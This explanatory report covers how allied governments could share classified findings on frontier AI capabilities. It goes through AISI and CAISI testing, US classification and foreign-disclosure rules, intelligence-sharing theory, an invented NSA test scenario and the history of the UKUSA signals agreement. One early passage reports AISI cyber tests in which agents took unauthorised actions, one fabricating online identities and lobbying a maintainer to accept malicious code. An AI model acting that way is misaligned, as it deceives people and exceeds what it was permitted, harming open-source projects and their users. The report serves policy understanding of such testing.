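# Classified information sharing among allied states about frontier AI capabilities

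## What allies would share about frontier AI, and who holds it

Classified information sharing about frontier AI is the exchange among allied governments, under secrecy rules, of what they know about the abilities of the most capable AI systems, where the hardware behind them is going, and how far rival states have got with their own. Allies have traded secrets about weapons, codes and adversaries since the 1940s. The closest such arrangement, the Five Eyes, joins the intelligence services of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In those exchanges, the government that shared a secret had usually made it or stolen it. With AI, a handful of companies, nearly all American, build the leading models and run the first tests on them. Most states that want the results produce none themselves, so they depend on a company or on another government that a company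 has told.

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run such models. A capability finding is a test result showing that a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a defended network. A government classifies information when it judges that release would damage national security. Only cleared officials, meaning people it has vetted, may then read the information. An ally's officials may read it only if the government that supplied it agrees.

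### Three kinds of information

Capability findings come from tests like one that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that examines frontier models, ran over four days in July 2026. Its staff put agents, meaning models that act on their own with software tools, through 122 runs of cyber tests using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, made up online identities and lobbied one maintainer to approve the change. AISI had switched off the companies' cyber filters and left the internet connection open, so the result measures what the model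 can do with those restrictions removed and is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would encounter.

The developer normally learns such things first because it has the model before anyone else, although in this case the government's testers made the discovery themselves. The developer can respond to a finding by tightening safeguards or holding back a release, and network defenders can prepare. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told MPs in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that AISI passes its understanding to the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre to protect critical infrastructure. Publishing a finding might cost the developer some business, but the worse harm would fall on whoever runs the vulnerable software, if the published account held enough detail for an attacker to repeat the work. AISI made the July results public,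 so some findings do not need to be secret.

Findings about frontier models also go out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, allies can use a finding about a new American model to predict what attackers will soon be able to download, but an ally that receives the finding six months late loses most of the warning time.

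Tracking the movement of compute is more like customs work. A typical item would trace one consignment, such as several thousand AI chips that a distributor buys in one country, ships through a second and delivers to a data centre in a third, where American export rules would have barred the sale. For scale, Narayan told the committee that he had negotiated for 100,000 graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, to come to Britain, and called it the largest such deployment in Europe. That purchase was lawful and public. When a shipment is diverted, the manufacturer, distributor, freight company and customs officer may each know only one leg of the journey, so there is reason to pool what they know. Export licensing officials and customs services can act on the combined information, and the seller can refuse the next order. Releasing it too early would warn the buyer to change route,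 might expose an informant inside one of the firms, and could ruin a wrongly suspected trader.

A country can host AI chips without controlling who uses them. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) put Britain's share of the world's AI computing capacity at around 4 per cent by location and around 0.1 per cent by sovereign control. Foreign cloud companies own and run most of the remaining capacity in Britain through a control plane, the software that determines who can use the machines. Amro Awad, one of the Oxford researchers, warned that if those companies or their governments restricted access, servers in Britain could become unusable. The cloud company probably also knows more than the host government about who is renting the machines and for what.

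The third kind, assessments of adversary AI programmes, does not always require spies, although it sounds the most like traditional espionage. In the best recent example, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. They published joint results one week later in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The leading models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.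 Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that, given a foothold, it could attack small and weakly defended networks by itself.

Moonshot was the first to know all this, or could have been, and after the release anyone could find it out by running the tests. But if a Chinese laboratory or ministry kept a model to itself, the first outsider to learn of it would probably be an intelligence service with an intercept or an informant. Carelessly releasing the service's assessment would cut off the intercept or endanger the informant. Officials who set export controls or defend networks in any allied country could use such an assessment. The Kimi K3 results also show that the categories overlap in practice, because a reader who wanted to know about a Chinese model also learned how far the best American ones can get.

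### How company knowledge reaches governments

In the United States, the companies deal with the government mainly through CAISI, a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Five developers have agreements with it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs with CAISI's predecessor in 2024, and a spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that those partnerships continue under updated terms. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

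Under these agreements the companies give CAISI pre-release access, so it can test models before they go on the market. By May 2026 the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators learn little about whether a model can write an attack if it refuses to try. The agreements also provide for tests in classified settings, where evaluators can presumably use problems drawn from secret material. The arrangement is voluntary, has no basis in statute, as The Next Web pointed out, and gives the government no power to block a release.

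CAISI needs specialists from other parts of government to judge a result about a pathogen or a reactor, and it finds them through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, which it chairs. The founding members in November 2024 were the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the security of classified networks; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. People from more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. They jointly develop tests, assess risks and carry out mock attacks. Companies know that, through the task force, what they show to a civilian standards office can reach an intelligence agency quite quickly.

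President Trump opened a second route in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the military and the intelligence agencies to maintain "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" and to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Government Executive (2026) listed the FBI and the offices of the National Cyber Director and the Director of National Intelligence among the bodies that must build these ties. The memorandum is mainly meant to put the models to use, but it also provides for partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology. In these partnerships, agencies may share threat intelligence, run joint exercises against a company's systems and help to vet its staff. The state and the developer would then share secrets with each other.

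The memorandum mentions allies once. It directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States, from chips and cloud services to finished applications, and the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies "as appropriate". This covers adversary programmes and foreign compute, but not capability findings about American models, which allies are least able to obtain by themselves. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may address those findings.

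"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Access could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving one to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not name the companies he was talking to or disclose whether any of them had yet handed over an unreleased model. The NSA has a formal reason to ask, because a June 2026 executive order has its director decide which systems count as covered frontier models, those whose hacking ability on a classified test brings them under the government's voluntary review. CAISI, which had been renamed CAISSI by November 2026, leads on unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super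 Intelligence (CAISSI)*. An ally whose only partner in Washington is CAISI may therefore be talking to the wrong office about the most serious cyber findings.

Britain also relies on a voluntary arrangement with foreign-owned companies. (Google DeepMind began in London, but its parent is American.) The AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it works with developers to equip governments to understand the risks of AI and to help the companies strengthen their systems. In return for giving AISI access, a developer gets a list of weaknesses to fix. According to Narayan in July 2026, Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-release access to the closed frontier models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. In January, he had declined to tell a member of Parliament which developers had given AISI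 such access. His written answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that the government gives no running commentary because of "commercial and security sensitivities".

The quality of AISI's access is disputed. Charlie Maynard, a member of the Business and Trade Committee, said to Narayan that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had only interim results, from a compressed testing period, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan replied that AISI had carried out a pretty full set of evaluations and offered to send the committee the details. He nonetheless called Britain's access to the models "very tenuous" and did not rule out putting that access into law. A British statute would have limited reach over companies that incorporate and train their models elsewhere, so it makes sense that he prefers to make AISI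 useful to them.

### An unequal alliance

The United States has the frontier AI developers and, by Narayan's figure, about 75 per cent of the world's data centre capacity. Its civilian testing office, CAISI, has surprisingly little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, and noted that CAISI had no permanent head. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counted a government loan, which brings the year's funding to about $15 million, and reported that AISI had almost six times that funding and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year. Transformer also observed that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities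 found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is decent evidence of AISI's skill but weaker evidence that CAISI is failing, since CAISI may report to companies and agencies in private, and the administration had by then curbed its publications.

Britain's skill in testing gives it something to trade, but no control over the models. When the US government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models in mid-2026, the company had to suspend access to them until officials partly lifted the restrictions. Defense One reported that even parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that questioned Narayan, complained that Washington had delayed British access to advanced models. The same week, another Commons committee warned that British scientists could lose key technologies "at a whim", as Times Higher Education put it in *UK scientists at risk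 of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

If Narayan is right that nobody else gets the three companies' closed models before release, then Canada, Australia, New Zealand and every ally outside the Five Eyes have no early access of their own. The Oxford researchers would have Britain join Canada, France, Japan and South Korea in building frontier systems, which would eventually give those countries secrets of their own to exchange. Australia took a quicker route in May 2026, when it agreed with Britain that their AI institutes would share information on frontier capabilities, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. But Britain's own access depends on the American companies' consent. If AISI passed Australia something a developer had shown it in confidence, and the developer objected, Britain has no law that would oblige the company to let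 AISI see its next model.

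## How classified information passes between allied governments

Governments that share secrets already have a rule for cases like the one where Britain passes a developer's results to Australia. Under originator control, whoever first supplied a secret decides who else may see it. Between states, this is called the third-party rule, and it forbids a recipient from passing a secret to another country without the supplier's consent. Much of the paperwork around classified information exists so that suppliers can rely on recipients to follow this rule. The American rules matter most here, because most findings about frontier models originate in the United States, and the US government has published many of its rules.

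### Levels, clearances and markings

American officials classify information under President Obama's executive order *Classified National Security Information* (White House, 2009). The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it, which is hard to show for something a company discovered by itself. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include intelligence sources, secrets received from foreign governments, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. The official must also be able to describe the damage a leak would do. Information is Confidential if the expected harm to national security is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". Officials may not classify information to hide a mistake or restrain competition. Classification lasts ten years unless they can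 name an earlier date, and they can extend it to 25. Ten years is a long default for a finding about an AI model that attackers may match within months.

To read classified information, a person must have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning that their official work requires the information. Whoever holds the document must check the recipient's identity, clearance and need to know before handing it over, according to an American briefing pamphlet in The Black Vault, an online archive of government records. A cleared official who works on submarines is therefore not entitled to read a report about AI.

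Most intelligence documents also carry a releasability marking, a label showing which countries may receive them. NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", excludes all foreign readers, including those from close allies. REL TO is followed by a list of permitted countries, so officials may give a report marked REL TO USA, AUS, GBR to Australia and Britain but not to Canada. Authors also mark individual paragraphs, and one report often contains both NOFORN and REL TO paragraphs.

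A US agency may pass a classified document to another US agency without asking the originator, unless the originator has marked it as needing permission. Sharing the document with a foreign government requires a separate decision.

### The American decision to share

In 2013, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, set out the procedure for sharing intelligence with foreign governments in *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*. Under this procedure, agencies may share intelligence only when they can expect an identifiable benefit to the United States. A companion document, ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, gives examples of such benefits, including getting information of similar worth in return or supporting an alliance.

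A US agency that wants to share classified information with an ally first checks the document's marking. If the marking names the ally, the agency can share the information. If the document is recent and has no restrictive marking, the agency's own foreign disclosure officer may decide. Otherwise the agency must ask the originator, which weighs the benefit against the risk to its sources and judges whether the ally will protect the information adequately. To judge this, the originator can consult a counterintelligence assessment or the American embassy. Adequate protection means the ally will guard the information about as well as the United States does, use it only for the stated purpose and pass it to nobody else without permission.

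The originator should normally answer a request within seven working days. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing, and the requester may then propose softer wording. If the agencies still disagree, they take the dispute to their heads and then to the Director of National Intelligence, who makes the final decision. Only government officials may make these decisions.

ODNI also distinguishes disclosure, in which foreign officials see or hear the intelligence but keep no copy, from release, in which they receive a copy to keep. Disclosure lets a cautious originator show an ally the evidence without losing control of the document.

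The third-party rule also binds the United States, so American officials may not pass on a foreign partner's intelligence without that partner's consent, even when everyone in Washington wants to share it. They generally need the Director's approval to give a country intelligence about itself, for example to tell an ally that its own companies are diverting chips. Classified military information and Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets, have separate disclosure rules.

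Allies usually sign a security agreement before they exchange much classified information. Each government promises to protect the other's secrets roughly as it protects its own, to use them only for the agreed purpose, and not to pass them to third countries. The two governments also agree on which of their classification levels correspond, which takes some care because their levels can differ. Britain, for instance, has had no level called Confidential since 2014. The agreement allows exchange but usually doesn't oblige either government to share any particular secret. Among the Five Eyes, the UKUSA agreement went further by making sharing the normal practice for signals intelligence.

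When officials cannot send a whole report, they can write a sanitised version, which keeps the conclusion and removes what would reveal how they obtained it. American agencies often put this text below a "tearline" in the original report so that it can be shared separately. An officer has to read the report, pick out what the ally needs and rewrite it so that nobody can identify the source. In *The Case for Cooperation*, a 2022 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Jake Harrington and Riley McCabe argued that this work is too slow for the amount of data agencies now collect. They also objected that the disclosure rules for the whole US intelligence community do not distinguish the Five Eyes from any other foreign state, although individual agencies have found ways to share faster. They proposed letting more junior staff release agreed categories of information to close allies, and having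 AI draft tearlines for people to check. For findings about frontier AI capabilities, the delay is more worrying than the volume, which is probably manageable because there are only so many frontier models.

### Restricted information that is not classified

Much of what allies want to know about frontier AI is restricted by something other than classification, and the person who can release it is not the one who can release classified information. People often call it "classified" anyway, as they do any information they cannot get.

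Export-controlled technology need not be secret. Sending it abroad requires a government licence, as does releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States under the American doctrine of deemed export. The mid-2026 controls on Anthropic's models, for example, covered commercial products. The Chinese news service Cailian Press (2026) reported that they shut out foreign citizens, so access depended on nationality rather than security clearance. An ally that wants a classified technical manual may need approval under both disclosure rules and export controls, which DSCU (2024), the Pentagon's university for security cooperation, covers in the same textbook chapter.

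Commercially confidential information belongs to a company, which protects it by contract and trade secret law. Typical examples are a developer's training methods, customer list and the release date of its next model. The company can waive confidentiality whenever it likes. Someone who breaches it usually faces a lawsuit, whereas leaking classified information can bring a prison sentence.

Much information is unpublished but not classified. This was probably true of the British and American results on Kimi K3 in the few days before they were published, and keeping them secret would have gained the two governments very little.

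A single file about an unreleased American model might contain a classified test, export-controlled technical data and a confidential launch plan. An ally that got permission to see the test would still need an export licence for the technical data and the developer's consent for the launch plan.

### Why states share and why they hold back

The rules specify who may share classified information, but they don't explain why officials who are authorized to share it so often refuse. In *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* (2007), the political scientist James Igoe Walsh treated sharing as a bargain that either side can break. States enter it because a partner has something they could not get as easily alone, such as a well-placed listening post. Some states offer aid or diplomatic support in return instead of intelligence.

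Governments that share intelligence can easily cheat each other. A supplier can invent intelligence, exaggerate the quality of its source, or leave out facts that might lead the recipient to a decision the supplier does not want. A recipient can deliberately pass the secret to a third country, or lose it to a spy in its own ministry. In many other kinds of agreement, states make their conduct visible to one another, so cheating damages a state's reputation. This deterrent is weaker in intelligence sharing because intelligence services routinely hide their conduct, and a government that publicly accused its partner would have to reveal the secrets at issue.

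Walsh argues that states can guard against betrayal by forming a hierarchy, in which a dominant state pays for part of the work, supervises it and interprets the rules, and a weaker state accepts this in return for intelligence, money or protection. He expects such arrangements when both sides have a lot to gain, betrayal would do serious harm and supervision is affordable. His strongest evidence is the Gehlen Organization, a group of former German army intelligence officers who spied on the Soviet bloc for the United States after the Second World War. The Americans valued its reports but distrusted its members, some of whom were former Nazi party members who could be blackmailed. The CIA therefore placed its own staff in every department, demanded the names of employees and received all the organisation's reports. It gave up control only after West Germany joined NATO. The United States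 worried much less about Britain and used lighter controls, such as common security procedures and limits on who could read shared material.

The contrast fits the theory, but two cases, told mostly from American records, give it only limited support. The United States occupied West Germany and might have imposed supervision simply because it could. Walsh replies that Washington could also have collected the intelligence by itself, yet chose to pay for a German service that might betray it. Webb (2010), in *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, a review in the CIA's journal of Walsh's later book of the same name, reported mixed support for the book's four hypotheses. Webb also made a good objection to the idea of hierarchy, which is that Washington is not really the dominant party in an exchange, whatever its budget, when it badly needs information that few partners can supply.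 Britain's skill at testing AI models may give it some leverage of this kind.

Weaker partners can also decide that the terms of sharing have become too demanding. Allies are reassessing what they need from American intelligence and moving towards greater autonomy, according to the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026).

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson address a different problem, which remains even when the ally is completely trustworthy. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, they write that a government has a disclosure dilemma when revealing a fact would serve a shared goal but would also let others change their behaviour in ways that hurt the government. They write mainly about governments that have caught another state breaking international rules. Disclosure in these cases improves enforcement, but it also brings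 what they call adaptation costs when the target changes its codes, moves its equipment or arrests the informant. The dilemma requires both the gain and the loss. If the target cannot adapt, or already knows how it is being watched, the government loses little by disclosing what it knows.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy published evidence of Soviet missiles on the island and won much support. American officials lamented in an internal memo the following March that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978 American officials had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading them about a secret nuclear weapons programme. They kept quiet, although they recognised that publicity would help other countries to act against the programme.

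Carnegie and Carson think that sharing a sanitised version of intelligence usually fails, because the details that expose a source are often the ones that make a report useful. A peacekeeping mission that hears only that someone broke a ceasefire cannot check the claim or look for more evidence. Recipients also know that the supplier has an interest in the outcome and, without the details, may reasonably suspect manipulation. Sharing the details with only its closest allies helps a government when it needs only their support. On a nuclear question, though, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence and still need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

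*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) proposes that states give the details of their intelligence to an international body that can keep secrets, check the evidence and publish only its conclusion. To test the idea, Carnegie and Carson compiled data on intelligence disclosures and examined every known case of nuclear proliferation. After the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The rise in sharing is the more convincing result, because the agency's inspection powers also grew after the 1991 Gulf War, which could explain part of the fall in undeclared facilities.

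The theory also applies to company secrets. In a trade dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to hand over its shipbuilders' costs, arguing that competitors would benefit. The Europeans could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its firms or hiding a subsidy. An AI developer that refuses to let a government share a test result raises the same suspicion.

The argument only partly fits AI, since a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous has usually broken no international rule. The news gives an ally a warning. The adaptation costs apply fairly well, because attackers would learn what is now possible and rival developers would learn how far ahead the leader is. Carnegie and Carson's earlier paper, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, gives governments another reason for silence. Publicising violations can encourage more of them, because other states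 conclude that cheating is common and feel more threatened by it. News that one country has a model able to break into hardened networks could push its rivals to build one in much the same way.

### An invented case: a model that breaks into hardened networks

Suppose an American developer lends the NSA an unreleased model under the voluntary framework of June 2026. Under it, developers share certain models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). An NSA tester removes the safeguards and has the model attack a copy of a hardened government network with current defences and no planted weaknesses. The model takes full control in seven of ten attempts, typically in about nine hours. It exploits two previously unknown flaws in a remote-access product that allied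 governments also use.

The tester had built two other secrets into the network. One is an alarm designed around the habits of a foreign hacking group, which the NSA knows from intercepted messages. The other is a piece of malicious code that a European intelligence service supplied. The NSA could then produce these documents:

| | Full report | Version for allies | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
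| Marking | Top Secret, NOFORN | Secret, REL TO USA, AUS, CAN, GBR, NZL | Unclassified |
| Result | Seven successes in ten attempts, with a log of every command | The model took full control in most attempts, within about a working day, with safeguards off | An AI model broke into a well-defended test network under controlled conditions |
| Flaws | Both flaws, with working attack code | The product, the affected versions and settings that block the attack | Nothing until the manufacturer has a fix, then instructions for installing it |
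| Test network | Full layout, the intercept behind the alarm and the European code | The general type of network and which ordinary defences slowed the model | General advice on defence |
| Model | Developer, version, terms of access and planned release date | Developer and expected month of release, if the developer consents | Developer's name, if it consents |
| Who approves | An NSA official with authority to classify | An NSA foreign disclosure officer, plus the developer for details of the model | NSA officials responsible for public release, plus the developer, with timing agreed with the product's manufacturer |

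The disclosure officer cuts the intercept from the allied version because a reader who knew how the alarm worked could infer whose messages the NSA was reading. The officer also cuts the European code, because the NSA would need permission from the service that supplied it before sending it to the other four countries, and asking would take time.

The NSA wrote the report, so its own officers can decide what the allies see. If the civil agency that protects American infrastructure had wanted to warn Britain, it would have had to ask the NSA, which could take seven working days, close to a third of a 30-day window. If a civilian testing office had written the report, ODNI's procedure would not apply, because the office is not an intelligence agency, but Obama's order would still govern any classified material in the report. ODNI also bars the release of unpublished intelligence about a "U.S.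 person" unless special procedures authorise it, and a company incorporated in the United States generally counts as one. If the NSA's lawyers treat the finding as intelligence about the developer, they may replace its name with "a US company" before the NSA shares the report.

If a developer lends its model to the US government under a confidentiality agreement, the government may use the results for national security but must get the company's written consent before showing unpublished details of the model to anyone outside the US government. This gives the developer a veto that has no equivalent in ordinary intelligence. The NSA does not need a hacking group's permission to tell Britain what the group has been doing. A foreign service that supplied a secret can object to sharing it further, but it has a reason to keep the exchange going because it wants intelligence in return. The developer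 is the subject of the report and also owns the model being tested. It can refuse because it fears for its share price, or because the British officials who would read the report also test its competitors' models.

The Director of National Intelligence settles disputes between agencies but has no power under the disclosure rules to overrule a company, so the government also has no one to appeal to. It could ignore the agreement and risk a lawsuit, but it would probably worry more about losing the developer's cooperation on the next model, since the developer takes part voluntarily.

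The veto does not have to cover everything. NSA staff found the two flaws on their own network, in another company's product, so the agency could argue that it can send allies the protective settings without anyone's consent. British administrators would then close the holes without learning that the model had found them in nine hours, so they would be no better prepared for its release, when it might find others.

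The developer could bypass the NSA by lending the model directly to AISI, subject to any export controls. British testers could then run it against their own network. If they got the same result, Britain would be the originator of a new finding, and the NOFORN marking on the American report would not apply to it. Whether Britain could then tell Australia would depend on AISI's agreement with the developer.

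If Canada lacks early access, its officials have no second route to the information and would have to take the American summary on trust. They might wonder whether Washington was exaggerating the danger to justify new export controls. If the developer agreed, the NSA could invite a cleared Canadian tester to read the logs in a secure room and leave without a copy, which would count as disclosure rather than release. That would resolve much of the Canadians' doubt.

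All this assumes the allies have a few weeks. If criminals began exploiting the two flaws against hospitals on the second day, officials could use the separate procedure in ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release*. When there is an imminent threat to life, Obama's order also lets an agency head share classified information with people who lack clearance. Those powers apply only to the government's secrets, so officials would still need the developer's consent to name the model, unless the agreement included an emergency clause.

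## What signals intelligence sharing shows

By default, the Five Eyes share the signals intelligence their agencies gather by intercepting communications and other electronic transmissions. An official needs a reason to withhold it, whereas the ordinary American procedure requires a reason to disclose. Political quarrels have strained the arrangement several times in eighty years without ending it, so it is an attractive precedent for allies who want to pool what they know about frontier AI.

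### How the arrangement arose

During the Second World War the US Army and Navy dealt separately with British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand codebreakers, according to the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. In June 1943 the US War Department approved an agreement with the Government Code and Cypher School, the British codebreaking organisation at Bletchley Park. The text, in the NSA's *Agreement between British Government Code and Cipher School and U.S. War Department* (1943), committed both sides to exchange everything they learned about the codes of the Axis armies, air forces and secret services. The Americans took main responsibility for Japanese codes and the British for German and Italian ones. The agreement did not cover diplomatic messages or the traffic of neutral countries.

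Britain and the United States both thought that duplicating the work on German machine ciphers would waste people and increase the risk of a leak. Britain therefore gave Washington the intelligence it wanted from these ciphers, and American codebreakers came to Britain to learn the work on British machines. Research into new ways to break the ciphers took place in Washington. The British kept much of the control because the head of their codebreaking school decided what went to commanders in the field. Commanders could attack a target revealed by deciphered messages only after reconnaissance had also looked for it, so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack. Major General George Strong, the head of US Army intelligence, recommended the deal to his superiors because it met the army's immediate needs and would give its people the experience to become independent.

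After the war, officials had to decide how much of this to keep. General Bissell, one of the American negotiators, wanted as few reservations as possible because he thought they would weaken the partnership and might make each side suspicious of the other, according to minutes from October 1945 in The Black Vault. The two governments signed what became the UKUSA agreement on 5 March 1946. GCHQ, the successor to the Bletchley Park school, did not officially acknowledge it until 2006, according to AP's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*, and the public first saw the text in 2010.

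The NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) dates Canada's entry to 1948 and Australia and New Zealand's to 1956. These countries were not parties to the agreement, but Britain and the United States did not treat them as outsiders. American codebreakers could deal with Australia or New Zealand only through Britain or with its approval, but needed only to hear Britain's views before dealing with Canada. Hager Ben Jaffel and Srdjan Vucetic, in *Beyond Five Eyes Intelligence* (2026), count imperial entanglements among the relations that shaped the partnership. Japan and South Korea, whose help would matter a great deal in AI, would have to build the same trust by other means.

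### The working rules

The negotiators listed six kinds of work whose results they would exchange:

- collecting messages
- acquiring documents and equipment used in foreign communications
- traffic analysis, which means studying the pattern of messages without reading them
- breaking codes
- decrypting and translating messages
- finding out how foreign communications services were organised and equipped

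The list in the NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), a draft from November of that year, is practically the same as the one in a redraft of October 1956, which the agency released with its *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955).

Each government could make exceptions. It needed the other's agreement to withhold the results of its work on a particular country's messages, but it could decide alone to withhold a method or technique when its "special interests" required. It then had to notify the other government and describe what it was withholding well enough to convey why it mattered, though it judged for itself whether the description was good enough. Officials had disagreed about how far to go, and minutes from November 1945, released by the NSA, show that the secretariat offered them three versions to choose from.

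The 1945 draft defines the foreign communications covered by the exchange to exclude those of the United States and the British Commonwealth. The AP report calls the agreement a deal not to spy on one another, but the draft contains no such promise.

The agreement's appendices contained more detailed rules, and the NSA's *Tabular Comparison of Appendices to U.S.-British Comint Agreement* compares their 1946 and 1948 versions. Both versions required each agency to send the other all its raw intercepts, finished reports and technical material "without request", along with information about its priorities and facilities. The 1948 version also covered planned facilities. An ally that had to request each item, as under the ordinary American procedure, would first have to know that it existed.

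Sharing this much depended on common security rules. Each side sent the other its regulations so that both could check that they agreed. They divided the material into "special intelligence", mostly from deciphered messages, and the less sensitive "traffic intelligence", and restricted who could read each. After reading special intelligence, a person was not supposed to take a job with a risk of capture or interrogation for a year. For traffic intelligence, the wait was three months. The duty of silence never expired, and it applied even if a prominent person revealed the secret on the radio.

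The British and Americans also applied the third-party rule strictly. Neither could work with a third country on communications intelligence without the other's consent, and each had to share whatever it gained from that work. Each also needed the other's consent to pass the intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially. Either could leave the agreement at any time by giving notice.

The Five Eyes share intelligence by default, but not all of it in its original form. A leaked NSA item in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive* describes TICKETWINDOW, a system for sharing traffic from sensitive sources among the Five Eyes. Partners received sanitised traffic in return for taking part in a mutual exchange. The NSA thus protected its best sources even from its closest allies, although it let them suggest what to collect.

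### What made it last

A partner that left would lose material it could not easily replace. A radio signal that reaches an aerial in the Pacific may be undetectable in Maryland, so even a small country could contribute useful intelligence if it was in the right place. Britain could offer listening posts across its former empire. GCHQ's station in Cyprus covers the Middle East, and the station in Hong Kong reportedly helped the NSA during the Vietnam War. Statewatch's *National Archive publishes details of the 1946 UKUSA agreement for first time* credits Canada, Australia and New Zealand with a similar geographical spread, though it calls them junior partners.

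The NSA's *Regulations for the Coordination of British-U.S. Cryptanalysis* (1946), a draft appendix from February of that year, provided for a committee to allocate codebreaking tasks. By 1948 the two governments had chosen informal allocation instead, because neither could accept fixed commitments when its own ministers and generals might suddenly want something else. An agency that took on a task sent the results to its partner. If it had to drop the task, it warned its partner and tried to keep intercepting the messages if nobody else could hear them. This was probably wiser than the committee, since each side could rely on the other and still change its priorities.

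Canada's agreement with the United States explicitly made access to codebreaking methods depend on the work each country took on. Under the *CANUSA Agreement* (2021), which Canada's Communications Security Establishment released, each country's codebreaking centre received all the methods relevant to its tasks. It received other methods only if both centres thought the exchange worthwhile. Canada did not have to match American output, but it had to take on tasks to be guaranteed any methods.

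The agencies also kept staff at each other's headquarters, standardised their terminology and procedures, and ran dedicated communications lines. A British analyst who had spent years with American colleagues would have known whom to ring when a report failed to arrive. The effect of these habits is hard to separate from that of the partners' common language and common enemy, and written rules are only modest evidence of what officials did. Still, no government left in eighty years, though each could have done so by giving notice.

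### What governments cut, and what they kept

New Zealand is the oldest test of how the signals partnership treats a member that defies the United States. In early 1985 its government refused a visit by an American warship, the USS *Buchanan*, because Washington would not disclose whether it carried nuclear weapons. The United States ended joint exercises, suspended its defence commitment and reduced the flow of military and other intelligence reports, but it did not expel New Zealand from the signals partnership. The journalist Nicky Hager interviewed New Zealand intelligence staff for his book *Secret Power* (1996) and found that the exchange of intercepts had largely continued. New Zealand also opened a new satellite interception station at Waihopai in 1989. A leaked American diplomatic cable dated the full restoration of intelligence cooperation to August 2009. The penalties therefore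 lasted more than twenty years and mostly affected finished reports and military ties.

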